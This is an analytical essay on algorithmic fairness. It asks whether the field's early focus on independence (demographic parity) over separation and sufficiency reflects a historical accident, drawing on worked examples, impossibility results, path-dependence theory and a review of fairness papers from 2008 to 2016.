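# Is the Focus on Independence in the Fairness Literature a Historical Accident?

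## The three fairness criteria and what the accident claim says

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science that studies whether automated predictions and decisions treat people justly. Banks use such predictions to decide who gets a loan, courts to decide whom to hold before trial, and employers to decide whom to interview. Much of the time, researchers in the field have worked to find a mathematical test that a fair system would have to pass. One of the first tests computer scientists took up was independence, also called statistical parity or demographic parity. It requires a decision to have no statistical relation to group membership, so a bank that approves 30% of male applicants must also approve 30% of female applicants.

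Independence also came under attack early. In 2009, Toon Calders and two colleagues published a method for building classifiers that satisfy it. Three years later, *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2012) gave three examples meant to show that independence is inadequate. Equalized odds, the best-known criterion that compares error rates across groups, got that name only in 2016, the same year calibration became a matter of public dispute. Independence may therefore have become famous, and later known for its flaws, mostly because it came first. No published study seems to address this possibility directly, so the evidence has to come from the papers themselves and from neighbouring fields.

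### Attribute, label, score and decision

The usual vocabulary comes from *Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still sorts the main group criteria under the same three headings.

When a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, the protected attribute, A, is the characteristic, such as race or sex, that defines the groups being compared. The label, Y, is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict and is later checked against; here Y = 1 if the borrower repaid. The score, R, is the model's output, often an estimate of the chance that Y = 1. The decision, Ŷ, is whether to lend; the bank typically picks a threshold and lends to everyone who scores above it. A group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1.

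Each criterion describes how these quantities are related across a population. In the formulas below, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "among people with the same value of".

**Independence** requires that the score carry no information about group membership:

R ⊥ A

For a yes/no decision, independence means equal acceptance rates, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) for any two groups a and b. In practice, researchers often allow a small gap between the rates. The formula does not include the label, and much of the later argument depends on this.

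**Separation** requires the same thing within each class of outcome:

R ⊥ A | Y

Separation reflects the idea that people with the same label have an equal claim to acceptance, so group membership should make no difference among them. For a yes/no decision, it requires both the true positive rate (the share of people with Y = 1 whom the system accepts) and the false positive rate (the share of people with Y = 0 whom it accepts) to be equal across groups. This pair of conditions is also called "equalized odds."

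**Sufficiency** turns the conditioning around:

Y ⊥ A | R

Sufficiency requires that once an applicant's score is known, the applicant's group gives no further information about the outcome. Calibration within groups is a slightly stronger condition, which requires that in every group, a share r of the people with score r have Y = 1. A score that satisfies sufficiency can be calibrated within groups just by relabeling its values.

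### Two groups of 100

Suppose a company is hiring from two groups of 100 people each. 60 people in the first group and 40 in the second are qualified, and the label correctly records who they are. A perfect predictor selects exactly the qualified people, which is 60% of the first group and 40% of the second.

This predictor satisfies separation because in both groups it selects every qualified person and nobody else. It also satisfies sufficiency because in both groups everyone it selects is qualified and everyone it rejects is unqualified. It fails independence by 20 percentage points. The tutorial *Group Fairness Metrics* states that no perfect classifier can meet demographic parity when base rates differ.

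To satisfy independence, a company with perfect information would have to make mistakes knowingly. If it hires 50 people from each group, it must reject 10 qualified members of the first group and hire 10 unqualified members of the second. Any other hiring rate shared by both groups would also produce at least 20 errors.

Other selection rules give other combinations. The table compares five rules applied to the same 200 people. Each cell gives the percentage in the first group, then the percentage in the second.

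| Rule | Selected | Of the qualified, selected | Of the unqualified, selected | Of the selected, qualified | Of the refused, qualified | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 60 / 40 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | Separation, sufficiency |
| Best 50 from each group | 50 / 50 | 83 / 100 | 0 / 17 | 100 / 80 | 20 / 0 | Independence |
| Lottery for half of each group | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | Independence, separation |
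| Test that is right 80% of the time for everyone | 56 / 44 | 80 / 80 | 20 / 20 | 86 / 73 | 27 / 14 | Separation |
| Imperfect test with equally reliable results | 60 / 20 | 80 / 40 | 30 / 7 | 80 / 80 | 30 / 30 | Sufficiency |

The last two rows describe imperfect tests like those a real employer might use. In the fourth row, qualified people from both groups have the same chance of a job, but a pass is weaker evidence that someone is qualified if they are in the second group. In the fifth, a pass is equally strong evidence for both groups, but qualified members of the second group are half as likely to pass as qualified members of the first.

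### When the criteria conflict

No row of the table combines independence with sufficiency, and none combines all three criteria. That is no quirk of the numbers. *Classification* gives the conditions under which each pair becomes impossible:

- Independence and sufficiency cannot both hold if base rates differ between groups.
- Independence and separation cannot both hold if base rates differ, the label has only two values, and the score has some relation to the label. The lottery escapes because its result has no relation to anyone's qualifications.
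- Separation and sufficiency cannot both hold if base rates differ and the predictor is imperfect. For a yes/no decision a false positive rate above zero is enough.

Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved versions of the conflict between separation and sufficiency in 2016. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) explains that in Chouldechova's version, the conflict disappears only if the groups have equal base rates or the algorithm produces no false positives.

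Unequal base rates cause all three conflicts, but perfect prediction removes only one of them. A company that identified qualified people without error could satisfy separation and sufficiency together, but its hiring rates would still differ by 20 points between groups. This asymmetry is mathematical, so it would exist even if computer scientists had discussed the criteria in the reverse order.

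The conflict is also less absolute than the word "impossible" suggests. Hertweck and Räz, in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* (2021), treat each criterion as a quantity that a system can satisfy to some degree. They measure departure from independence by the mutual information between score and attribute, I(R; A), which is how much knowing one tells you about the other. It is zero when independence holds exactly. In the hiring example, taking 55 people from the first group and 45 from the second halves the gap in selection rates and causes 10 errors, whereas closing the gap completely causes 20.

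### Two claims about independence

"The focus on independence is a historical accident" could mean two different things.

The *prominence claim* is that independence became prominent because researchers discussed it first. This would explain why so many early papers on fair classification tried to equalize acceptance rates when other quantities were available.

According to the *target claim*, independence became the criterion people treat as problematic because it was the one under discussion when the critics wrote. There is fair evidence that independence has this reputation. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) calls demographic parity the simplest group criterion to state but says it has "serious design flaws". In *Group Fairness*, Räz (2021) observed that some computer scientists had come to see independence as an unsuitable measure, and traced this view at least in part to two influential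 papers, the one by Dwork and colleagues and a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro. Räz judged the papers' case against independence "rather weak".

Either claim could be true without the other. Anti-discrimination law might have made independence prominent for good reason, and critics might then have singled it out only because it was prominent. Or researchers might have come to independence first by chance, and critics might have found faults in it that they would have found at any time. The target claim also has to explain why independence in particular got a bad name, if it did, since its rivals have problems too. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) finds deep statistical limitations in both equal error rates and calibration.

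### What a historical accident requires

The economist Paul David gave the phrase "historical accident" its best-known technical use. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) asked why typewriters, and later computers, kept a keyboard layout that seemed awkward. For David, "historical accidents" consist in "the particular sequencing of choices made close to the beginning of the process", when passing and more or less random circumstances have the most influence.

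As the story goes, Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early typewriter in the late 1860s and early 1870s because its typebars jammed when struck in quick succession. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and other designs avoided the jamming problem. But touch typing, which arrived late in that decade, developed around Remington's keyboard. Typists learned that layout because most offices had it, which gave offices more reason to buy it. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

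David compares this to drawing balls from an urn. Each time someone draws a ball, they put it back with another of the same colour, so early draws change the odds of all later draws. In the version with strong enough feedback, one colour eventually makes up almost all the balls, and nobody can predict at the start which one.

The focus on independence is an accident in this sense only if a different order of events would probably have led to a different focus, and the actual order had nothing to do with the merits of the criteria. If researchers took up independence first because it was the best criterion for the problems they faced, the focus was not an accident. Merit is often the harder condition to assess. Economists have disputed whether August Dvorak's rival keyboard was really better than QWERTY, and if it was not, David's example is much weaker.

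The case of QWERTY also shows that a historical accident need not be random. Sholes had a good reason for moving the keys, but it had little to do with what makes a keyboard good for a touch typist. Independence may have become popular in a similar way. Alongside the moral reasons for its popularity, *Classification* gives a "more mundane reason", which is that independence is often the easiest criterion to handle mathematically and to build into an algorithm. That convenience helps researchers, but it isn't evidence that equal acceptance rates are fair. If independence came first because it was convenient, the accident claim survives, because the cause was unrelated to its merit as a fairness criterion.

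Path dependence is a different idea, though writers often conflate the two. It means that an early choice lasts because later work builds on it. Pierson (2000) describes it as a process of increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes the next step along it more attractive. In research, the increasing returns would come from shared software, standard test datasets, and the habit of comparing each new method with the previous one on the previous one's measure. The sociologist James Mahoney makes accident part of the definition. In passages that *Path dependency and contingency* (2012) quotes, he says that path-dependent sequences are highly sensitive to early events, that those events are contingent, and that inertia takes over afterwards.

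Accident and path dependence are better kept apart here, since independence might show either without the other. A good criterion can persist through inertia as easily as a bad one. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, similarly argues that a market process that cannot escape its history does not necessarily end in an inefficient result. Independence might also have had an accidental lead that disappeared once separation and sufficiency became familiar. That would be an accident with little or no path dependence, and it would have mattered for only a few years.

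In the philosophy of science, Kinzel's *State of the field* surveys arguments over whether scientific results could have turned out differently, and separates two meanings of "contingent". An outcome may be contingent because nothing beforehand settled it, or because it depended on particular earlier conditions and would have changed if they had. The accident claim is that the focus on independence was contingent in the second sense. It requires only that a different starting point would have led somewhere else, so it could be true even if people in 2009 had reasons for their choices. Kinzel also recommends specifying the kind of alternative one has in mind. The alternative here is modest, with the same criteria and theorems but a different distribution of attention and blame.

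### Rival explanations and the evidence that would decide

Two other explanations compete with order.

One alternative to the accident claim is that law and biased labels gave researchers good reasons to choose independence. US discrimination law already compared selection rates, and some writers call independence "disparate impact", after the legal doctrine. Bias in the labels is a separate reason. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that courts' risk models usually measure crime by re-arrest, so a group that the police arrest more readily will look more criminal in the data than it is. Loan repayment records can leave out informal lending, which immigrant communities have historically relied on more.

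In the hiring example, suppose that 50 people in each group are qualified, but past managers wrongly credited 10 members of the first group and overlooked 10 members of the second. The records then show 60 qualified people in the first group and 40 in the second. A predictor that matches these records perfectly satisfies separation and sufficiency, because both criteria treat the records as correct, yet it misjudges 20 people. It fails independence, which at least signals that something may be wrong. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) accordingly recommends independence (statistical parity) where the label is untrustworthy, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reports that it is widely used in practice and in legal frameworks where no objective label exists.

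The other rival explanation is that independence has real defects and critics found them. The obvious candidate, shown in the worked example, is that independence is the only one of the three criteria that a perfect predictor can violate. Dwork and colleagues raised further objections. This explanation competes mainly with the target claim, but sound objections aren't enough to establish it. If the same objections apply equally to separation or sufficiency, timing may still explain why critics singled out independence, even if the objections are correct.

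The observations that would help to decide between these explanations are as follows.

| Claim | Where to look | Counts for the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominence | Reasons in the early papers | Authors use independence because earlier papers did | Authors appeal to law or distrust their labels |
| Prominence | Links between early authors | Most uses trace back to one or two research groups | Unconnected groups reach independence separately |
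| Prominence | Fields with a different order | Whichever criterion came first gets the attention | Independence gets similar attention wherever it comes in the order |
| Target | Content of the objections | They apply equally to separation and sufficiency | They depend on a property that only independence has |
| Target | What the critics knew | They had no other group criterion in view | They compared several and singled out independence |
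| Target | Later criticism | Separation and sufficiency draw as much fire once familiar | Critics largely spare them |
| Target | Fields with a different order | Critics go for whichever criterion came first | Critics go for independence regardless |

If researchers went on using independence long after 2016, that would not settle whether the focus on it was an accident, because inertia would explain it and so would the criterion's continuing usefulness where labels are poor. The critics of independence in the two papers that Räz names may also have differed in whether they knew of an alternative. Hardt, Price and Srebro did, since they proposed equalized odds in the same paper in which they criticised independence.

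The comparison with other fields probably deserves the most weight. Kinzel doubts that historical evidence can settle arguments about contingency in science, largely because nobody can rerun the past and an opponent can dismiss any imagined alternative as speculation. For fairness criteria, there is a real case to compare, which is slightly better evidence than an imagined one. Researchers in educational testing developed similar criteria in the 1960s and 1970s, and the first influential one in that field, which Anne Cleary proposed in 1966, was related to sufficiency.

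## What computer scientists proposed between 2008 and 2015

Both claims about independence assume that early computer scientists concentrated on it. This is fairly easy to check because the field was small in those years. Researchers were working on two tasks. Žliobaitė (2015) calls them discrimination discovery and discrimination prevention in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*. Discovery is the search for signs of discrimination in records of past decisions. Prevention means training a model on those records so that it doesn't repeat the discrimination. Independence was the usual goal in prevention, but it was much less clearly the goal in discovery.

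The table lists the main proposals and what each is meant to equalize. The last column shows whether the fairness test compares predictions with recorded outcomes, as separation and sufficiency do.

| Year | Proposal | What should be equal, or nearly so | Uses recorded outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Discriminatory rules | Refusal rates for a protected group and for everyone in the same circumstances | No |
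| 2009 | Relabelled training data | Acceptance rates | No |
| 2010 | Modified naive Bayes | Acceptance rates | No |
| 2011 | Conditional discrimination | Acceptance rates among people who share a legitimate factor, such as education | No |
| 2011 | Situation testing | Decisions about people who differ only in group | No |
| 2012 | Individual fairness | Decisions about people who are similar for the task | No |
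| 2012 | Prejudice remover | The distribution of predictions in each group | No |
| 2013 | Learned representations | The distribution of each group over a set of prototypes | No |
| 2013 | Balanced residuals | The average difference between outcome and prediction | Yes |

### Discriminatory rules

The earliest proposal only partly fits the premise. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) studied classification rules, which are if-then patterns that a program extracts from a database. One rule might be that if an applicant is unemployed and lives in a certain district, the bank refuses the loan. The rule's confidence is the share of such applicants whom the bank refused.

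*Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) describes the test that Pedreschi's group applied to such rules. The analyst adds a condition about a protected group and measures how much the confidence rises. Suppose the bank refuses 30% of unemployed applicants from the district, but 60% of those who are also foreign. The ratio is 2, so the rule fails if the analyst's chosen limit, α, is below 2.

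The test compares foreign applicants with everyone else in their circumstances, so a bank could pass it while accepting far fewer foreigners overall. Without the other conditions, the ratio compares a group's rate with the rate for the whole population, and independence holds if the ratio is exactly 1. Žliobaitė's survey lists this simplified version among the measures that use only decisions and group membership.

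Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini moved closer to independence the next year. *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (2009) defined several measures on a rule's contingency table, the grid of counts that shows how many people in and out of the group got each decision. One measure was the difference between the two groups' rates. They also used their measures to correct rules inside a classifier, which extended their work from discovering discrimination to preventing it.

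### Relabelling the training data, step by step

Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, at Eindhoven, published an early method for prevention in 2009, in *Classifying without discriminating*. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, set it out in full. They define the discrimination of a classifier as

disc = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = w) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

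where w is the favoured group and b the deprived one. A classifier with disc = 0 satisfies independence. Their method, which they call "massaging", changes some of the labels in the training data before anyone trains the final model. They illustrate it with ten job applicants, five men and five women.

1. Measure the gap in the records. The employer accepted four of the men and two of the women, so disc is 40 percentage points.
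2. Train an ordinary classifier on the records and use it to score each applicant's chance of acceptance. The three rejected women score 40%, 2% and 2%. The four accepted men score 69%, 89%, 98% and 98%.
3. Calculate how many pairs of labels to change. The number is disc × n_b × n_w / n, where n_b and n_w are the sizes of the groups and n is the total. Here that is 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1.
4. Change the label of the highest-scoring rejected woman to "accepted" and that of the lowest-scoring accepted man to "rejected". Three of the five applicants in each group now have a positive label.
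5. Train a new classifier on the altered records. It doesn't need to know an applicant's sex when it makes a prediction.

Because of step 2, swapping the labels distorts the data less than a random swap would. The woman who scored 40% was nearly accepted, and the man who scored 69% had the lowest score of the accepted men.

Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, tried relabelling on a standard set of census records, where the task is to predict who has a high income. An ordinary decision tree was right 85.1% of the time, and the share of men it put in the high-income class was 17.9 points above the share of women. Deleting the sex column left that gap unchanged because other columns are correlated with sex. Relabelling cut the gap to 6.1 points and lowered accuracy to 83.5%. Some gap remained even though the altered training labels had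 none.

Kamiran and Calders did better with a variant that duplicates or drops borderline records instead of changing labels. On the census data, it reduced the gap from 16.48 to 3.32 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%.

Kamiran and Calders also proved how much accuracy a perfect predictor must lose to reduce disparity. If the total number of acceptances stays the same, each point of disparity removed lowers accuracy by 2 × (n_b / n) × (n_w / n) points. In the earlier hiring example the loss is 10 points, which matches the 20 errors among 200 people. For the census data, where about a third of the people are women, the theorem gives a loss of roughly 0.44 points per point of disparity. The variant with duplicated records lost about 0.13. Real classifiers can lose less because they are unsure about borderline cases, so some of the changed predictions turn out to be right. Accuracy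 in all these figures means agreement with the original records, and Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on it "may be debatable" when a biased process produced those records.

They measured discrimination as a difference in rates for mostly statistical reasons. The difference resembles the quantity in a standard test of whether two proportions differ, and it is easy to understand. They add that one could argue similarly for a ratio or for mutual information. But every option they mention measures departure from independence, and none compares error rates.

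### Two more methods aimed at independence

In 2010 Calders and Sicco Verwer published three ways of modifying naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats a person's characteristics as unrelated to one another once the class is known. In their abstract, reprinted in TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020), they describe the goal as classification "restricted to be independent" of a sensitive attribute. The most successful of the three learns separately for men and women how each characteristic relates to income. It then adjusts the modelled shares of men and women in each income class until the gap in predictions between them is close to zero.

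Kamishima and colleagues reran Calders and Verwer's version of naive Bayes on the census data. The gap in the data was 19 points, and ordinary naive Bayes had widened it to 33, probably because high-earning women were rare in the records and classifiers tend to discard rare patterns. The modified version brought the gap to almost exactly zero, while accuracy fell from 82.2% to 81.3%.

Kamishima and colleagues modified logistic regression, which normally picks the model that best fits the training data. Their version adds a penalty that grows with the mutual information between the prediction and the protected attribute, and a parameter η sets the penalty's weight. With no penalty, the model was 85.1% accurate and had a gap of 18.9 points. At η = 15, accuracy was 80.1% and the gap was 5.0 points. At η = 30, accuracy was 76.9% and the gap was 1.0 point.

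That last result is worse than it looks, because only about 24% of the people in the data had high incomes. A program that predicted a low income for everybody would have been right about 76% of the time and would have had no gap. Kamishima and colleagues accept that Calders and Verwer's method removes disparity more efficiently, but point out that their own can rely on characteristics unrelated to sex, whereas the older method raises the scores of all women alike.

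They took the dataset and the measure from the earlier work, and called the difference in rates the "Calders-Verwer score". Their aim was broader than preventing discrimination. They wanted to keep any chosen piece of information out of a prediction, such as a user's politics when a social network recommends friends, or data that a contract forbids a firm to use. They also compared fairness to privacy, with the protected attribute as the secret and the prediction as the leak. This comparison leads naturally to independence, because a prediction that is independent of the protected attribute reveals nothing about it. This argument for independence doesn't rely on earlier papers, and it has little to do with whether equal acceptance rates are just.

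### Critics of independence who built a system around it

*Fairness Through Awareness* criticized independence, also called statistical parity. A year later, three of its five authors, Cynthia Dwork, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel, returned to the subject in *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013). The introduction repeats the criticism that statistical parity can still permit outcomes that are blatantly unfair to individuals, but the paper then makes statistical parity one of its system's main goals.

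The system replaces each person's record with a set of probabilities over "prototypes", which are artificial reference points in the data. The closer a record is to a prototype, the higher its probability of being assigned there. Training balances three aims:

- the average probability of each prototype should be the same in both groups;
- the prototypes should preserve as much as possible of the original record;
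- predictions made from them should be accurate.

The model's prediction for a person is an average of values attached to the prototypes, weighted by that person's probabilities, so two groups with the same average probabilities get the same average prediction. On the census data, the groups' probabilities differed by at most 0.0027 for any prototype. When the same representation was used to predict a person's age group, which it had not been built for, the disparity between men and women fell by more than 97% compared with a model trained on the raw records, while accuracy fell by less than 7%.

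Zemel and colleagues were critics of parity, but they pursued it alongside individual fairness, which they measured by comparing each person's prediction with those of the people nearest to them in the data. The 2012 framework required somebody to supply a measure of how similar any two people are, and they admit that this may be unrealistic. Parity needs no such measure. It also suits the arrangement they had in mind, in which an impartial party prepares the representation and commercial vendors build classifiers on top of it. The impartial party can equalise the groups without knowing what each vendor will predict, whereas a criterion defined by outcomes would be much harder to apply at that stage.

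There is also a more mundane reason. Zemel and colleagues compared their system with older ones on accuracy and discrimination because the earlier papers by Kamiran and Calders and by Kamishima's group had considered both. This is direct evidence for the prominence claim, but it concerns only their choice of measures for the comparison, not their idea of fairness.

The paper ends with a complaint, already slightly out of date, that "all formulations of fairness thus far aim to eliminate all bias", and a call for a formulation that would not force equality or quotas.

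### What does not fit

In 2011 Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, two of whom had helped to make independence the standard goal, proposed a way to allow for legitimate differences. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a university with two courses. One course accepts half of its applicants and the other a tenth, regardless of sex. If 80 men and 20 women apply to the less selective course and the rest apply to the other, the university accepts 42 men and 18 women. The choice of course explains the whole 24-point gap in acceptance rates.

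Žliobaitė's survey gives the general calculation. Start with the overall gap and subtract the part that the explanatory factor, Z, accounts for:

unexplained gap = overall gap − Σ p(z) × [P(Z = z | A = w) − P(Z = z | A = b)]

Here p(z) is the acceptance rate that people with Z = z ought to have, usually the average of the two groups' actual rates. For the university the sum is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (−0.6) = 0.24, so nothing is left over. The underlying requirement is equal acceptance rates among people with the same value of Z:

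Ŷ ⊥ A | Z

This condition has the same form as separation, but it conditions on Z instead of the label. The usual examples of Z were education and choice of course, so nobody had arrived at equalized odds, although that only required using the label as Z. Computer scientists therefore knew of more than raw parity before 2016.

The two proposals about individuals are further from independence. In situation testing, which Binh Luong, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini adapted for data mining in 2011, the analyst takes a person from the protected group and looks for people in other groups with nearly the same characteristics. If those people got a different decision, that suggests discrimination. Individual fairness in *Fairness Through Awareness* rests on a similar idea. But independence also appears in that paper, whose abstract describes an adaptation for "fair affirmative action" that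 guarantees statistical parity and treats similar people as similarly as it can within that limit.

Balanced residuals, which Calders and several colleagues suggested in 2013, are the only proposal in the table that uses recorded outcomes to judge fairness. A residual is the recorded outcome minus the prediction, and the criterion requires the average residual to be the same in both groups. A score that is calibrated within groups always passes, since its average residual is zero in each group. The criterion is much weaker than calibration, because large errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Like separation and sufficiency, it treats the records as correct, and Žliobaitė warns against relying on it when the records are discriminatory. Still, a criterion based on prediction errors was available before 2016, and one of the people most responsible for independence had proposed it.

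### How contemporaries described the field

By 2015 independence was the standard measure of discrimination. In a survey, Žliobaitė calls the difference in acceptance rates "the most popular measure in early work" and cites six papers for it. The survey describes eight measures that consider only group membership and the outcome or prediction, without allowing for legitimate explanations. For a yes/no decision and two groups, all of them except balanced residuals indicate no discrimination exactly when acceptance rates are equal. In a workshop paper from the same year, Žliobaitė keeps the difference in acceptance rates but adjusts it. A classifier's overall acceptance rate limits how large the difference can be, and a classifier that accepts nobody has a difference of zero, so Žliobaitė divides the difference by the largest one possible at that rate.

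Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, also say that demographic parity "appears in many papers". They were introducing a rival criterion, so they had some reason to present independence as the established view. They also set aside the rule-based work that began in 2008 because, they say, it does not relate easily to their statistical approach. This is reasonable for their purposes, but it makes the earlier literature look more uniform than it was.

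Researchers at the time did not all equate fairness with independence, either. Žliobaitė's survey defines a fair model as one that treats similar people similarly and in which differences between groups are no larger than legitimate characteristics justify. It uses the raw difference in rates mainly to build conditional measures. Žliobaitė also complains that researchers had not agreed on a definition, and that new papers often introduced a new measure along with an algorithm to optimise it. The other survey of the period, by Andrea Romei and Salvatore Ruggieri in 2014, covered law, economics and statistics as well as computer science. According to Žliobaitė, it briefly described the measures but didn't analyse or compare them.

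The premise therefore holds for the main methods of building fair classifiers but is too strong for the literature as a whole. A safer claim is that none of these proposals required equal error rates, and that the one criterion based on prediction errors attracted little notice.

Independence also owed a good deal of its early prominence to a few people. Calders was an author of four of the six papers that Žliobaitė cites for the difference in rates, as one would expect if independence had spread from one group. The other two papers came from Pedreschi's group and Zemel's, and Zemel's group seems to have arrived at the idea separately. In slides also titled *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2023) recall that the work began in the summer of 2010, when Zemel and Pitassi visited Dwork at Microsoft and they read philosophy and economics papers together. The slides do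 not mention any data-mining papers from that summer. The groups knew of each other by 2012, because Zemel, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt listed Calders and Dino Pedreschi as invited speakers when they proposed a workshop on fairness.

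## The view that timing made independence the target

Before 2016, anyone who wanted to criticise a group fairness criterion had little to choose from besides independence. The target claim starts from that fact. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. When critics first wrote about group fairness, independence was the main criterion available to criticise.
2. People who propose a new criterion need to show that it improves on an old one, so they look for faults in whatever came before.
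3. Later authors repeated these criticisms by citation and rarely checked whether other criteria had the same faults.
4. Separation and sufficiency came later and escaped this early scrutiny.

If all four are true, independence would probably have got its bad reputation even if its faults were no worse than its rivals', and another criterion would have got that reputation if it had come first. The criticisms can be true and this argument still works, as long as something other than their content explains why they were directed at independence.

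### What the first critics had in view

The first premise is right about 2012. *Fairness Through Awareness* refers to "statistical parity (or group fairness)", as if the two were the same. It considers no other group criterion, and the alternative it proposes, individual fairness, doesn't compare groups.

They don't seem to have found independence in the recent literature, however. They cite none of the data-mining papers that had proposed it, and they introduce it by saying that it "appears desirable, as it equalizes outcomes", which suggests that they thought of it as the natural first idea. This is a problem for the accident view, because if independence is what most people think of first when they try to define fairness between groups, it would probably have come first even if events had gone differently. Educational testing, where a relative of sufficiency came first, is some evidence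 against that.

By 2016 the premise was no longer true of the critics. Hardt and colleagues discuss independence, separation and sufficiency in one paper, under the names "demographic parity", "equalized odds" and "matching frequencies". The idea of comparing errors was not entirely their own. NIPS (2016), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published six anonymous reviews of it. One reviewer pointed out that the idea of equalizing errors across groups was already "buried" in a law article by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, though nobody had turned it into an explicit measure.

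### Critics with proposals of their own

There is good evidence for the second premise. Foulds and Pan (2020), in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, observe that critics of independence are usually defending an alternative. They add that many authors had used independence but few had explicitly defended it. They suggest that researchers would find it hard to justify fairness as a deep and complex field if simple parity were enough. They also mention sceptical peer reviewers and angry objections after conference talks, which might have kept some defenders quiet.

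Foulds and Pan do not count papers, so this is their impression as researchers in the field. They also have a stake in the matter, because they had proposed a measure in the same family as independence. But the main critical papers fit their description.

*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) studies a lender who repeatedly chooses among applicants from several groups and learns from experience who repays. It describes two problems with independence and then presents, as a contrast, its own criterion that the lender must never favour a worse applicant over a better one. Hardt and colleagues likewise criticise independence in their introduction, and conclude that their own measure "remedies the main conceptual shortcomings of demographic parity". Their slides from November 2016 also present the objections to independence first and the "suggested notion" straight after.

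Moritz Hardt was more explicit in a September 2016 blog post. He wrote that dozens of papers had proposed some form of independence, and that he wanted to discourage people from writing more unless they could explain well why it suited their application. He said his more important reason for dwelling on its faults was that they pointed towards the better measure he would introduce in his next post. He granted that independence was reasonable for some applications, but Foulds and Pan quote him as calling any paper that adopted it as a general measure of fairness "fundamentally flawed".

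The post is the closest any of these critics came to confirming the second premise, because Hardt openly used the failure of independence to introduce equalized odds. It also links the target claim to the prominence claim. He criticised independence partly because so many people were using it, and a criterion that nobody used would hardly have needed the warning. (As a deterrent, the post had limited success. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) is yet another method for satisfying independence, and *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) still counts it among the dominant criteria.)

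A NIPS reviewer told Hardt and his co-authors that independence was appropriate in many situations and that they need not set their proposal against it, but the version they released in October still did.

Their experiment also used independence as a point of comparison. Hardt and colleagues took 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and calculated how much profit a lender would keep under various rules, as a share of the most it could make:

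| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same score threshold for every race | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity (equal true positive rates only) | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Independence | 69.8% |

They emphasise that equal opportunity costs the lender less than a quarter of what independence costs. Equalized odds, the first criterion they define, costs about two-thirds as much as independence (19.8% of the maximum profit against 30.2%), so on these data the difference between those two is one of degree.

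The criterion that Joseph and colleagues proposed also slows down the search for the best policy, though it never rules that policy out. In their simplest case, the number of rounds needed to perform reasonably well grows in proportion to the number of groups, k, for an ordinary algorithm, and to k³ for a fair one. Doubling the number of groups therefore doubles the rounds an ordinary algorithm needs and multiplies the rounds a fair one needs by eight.

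These authors also attacked criteria other than independence. Hardt and colleagues complain that individual fairness needs a measure of similarity that may be hard to obtain. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), which argues for causal criteria, criticises independence and then makes much the same complaint about individual fairness. So the incentive seems to encourage criticism of earlier proposals in general. It would have affected independence most, because independence was the oldest and most widely used group criterion.

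The 2018 paper *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* mentions, as a drawback of independence, that it can contradict equalised odds or calibration. This fits the accident view particularly well, because the conflict is mutual and so is no more a fault of independence than of the other two.

### How the objections spread

Later authors did repeat the objections by citation, as the third premise says, and some of the objections changed along the way.

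According to Hardt and colleagues, Dwork's group had "already argued" that independence was seriously flawed for two reasons. The first is that independence allows a firm to accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, which is close to one of the three examples in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012). The second is that independence rules out a perfect predictor when base rates differ, but none of the three examples shows this.

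The nearest passage comes later in that paper. It describes a minority, a tenth of the population, whose members mostly have low credit scores. If an advertiser has to satisfy independence, it must show the minority the better loan offers as often as it shows them to everyone else. If it also has to treat similar people similarly, it must do the same for people outside the minority with equally low scores, and so must treat nearly everybody alike, whatever its commercial interests. The difficulty comes from combining the two fairness requirements. The paper proposes a method that guarantees independence but relaxes the requirement to treat similar people similarly when they belong to different groups.

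Still, *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (2020) credits the perfect-predictor objection to the 2012 paper by Dwork and her colleagues, along with a later paper. It also credits them with the idea that independence itself can make some groups look worse than others and so lead to a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the original example, however, the harm comes from somebody who deliberately picks unqualified members of a group to justify discriminating against it later, and the complaint is only that independence doesn't rule this out.

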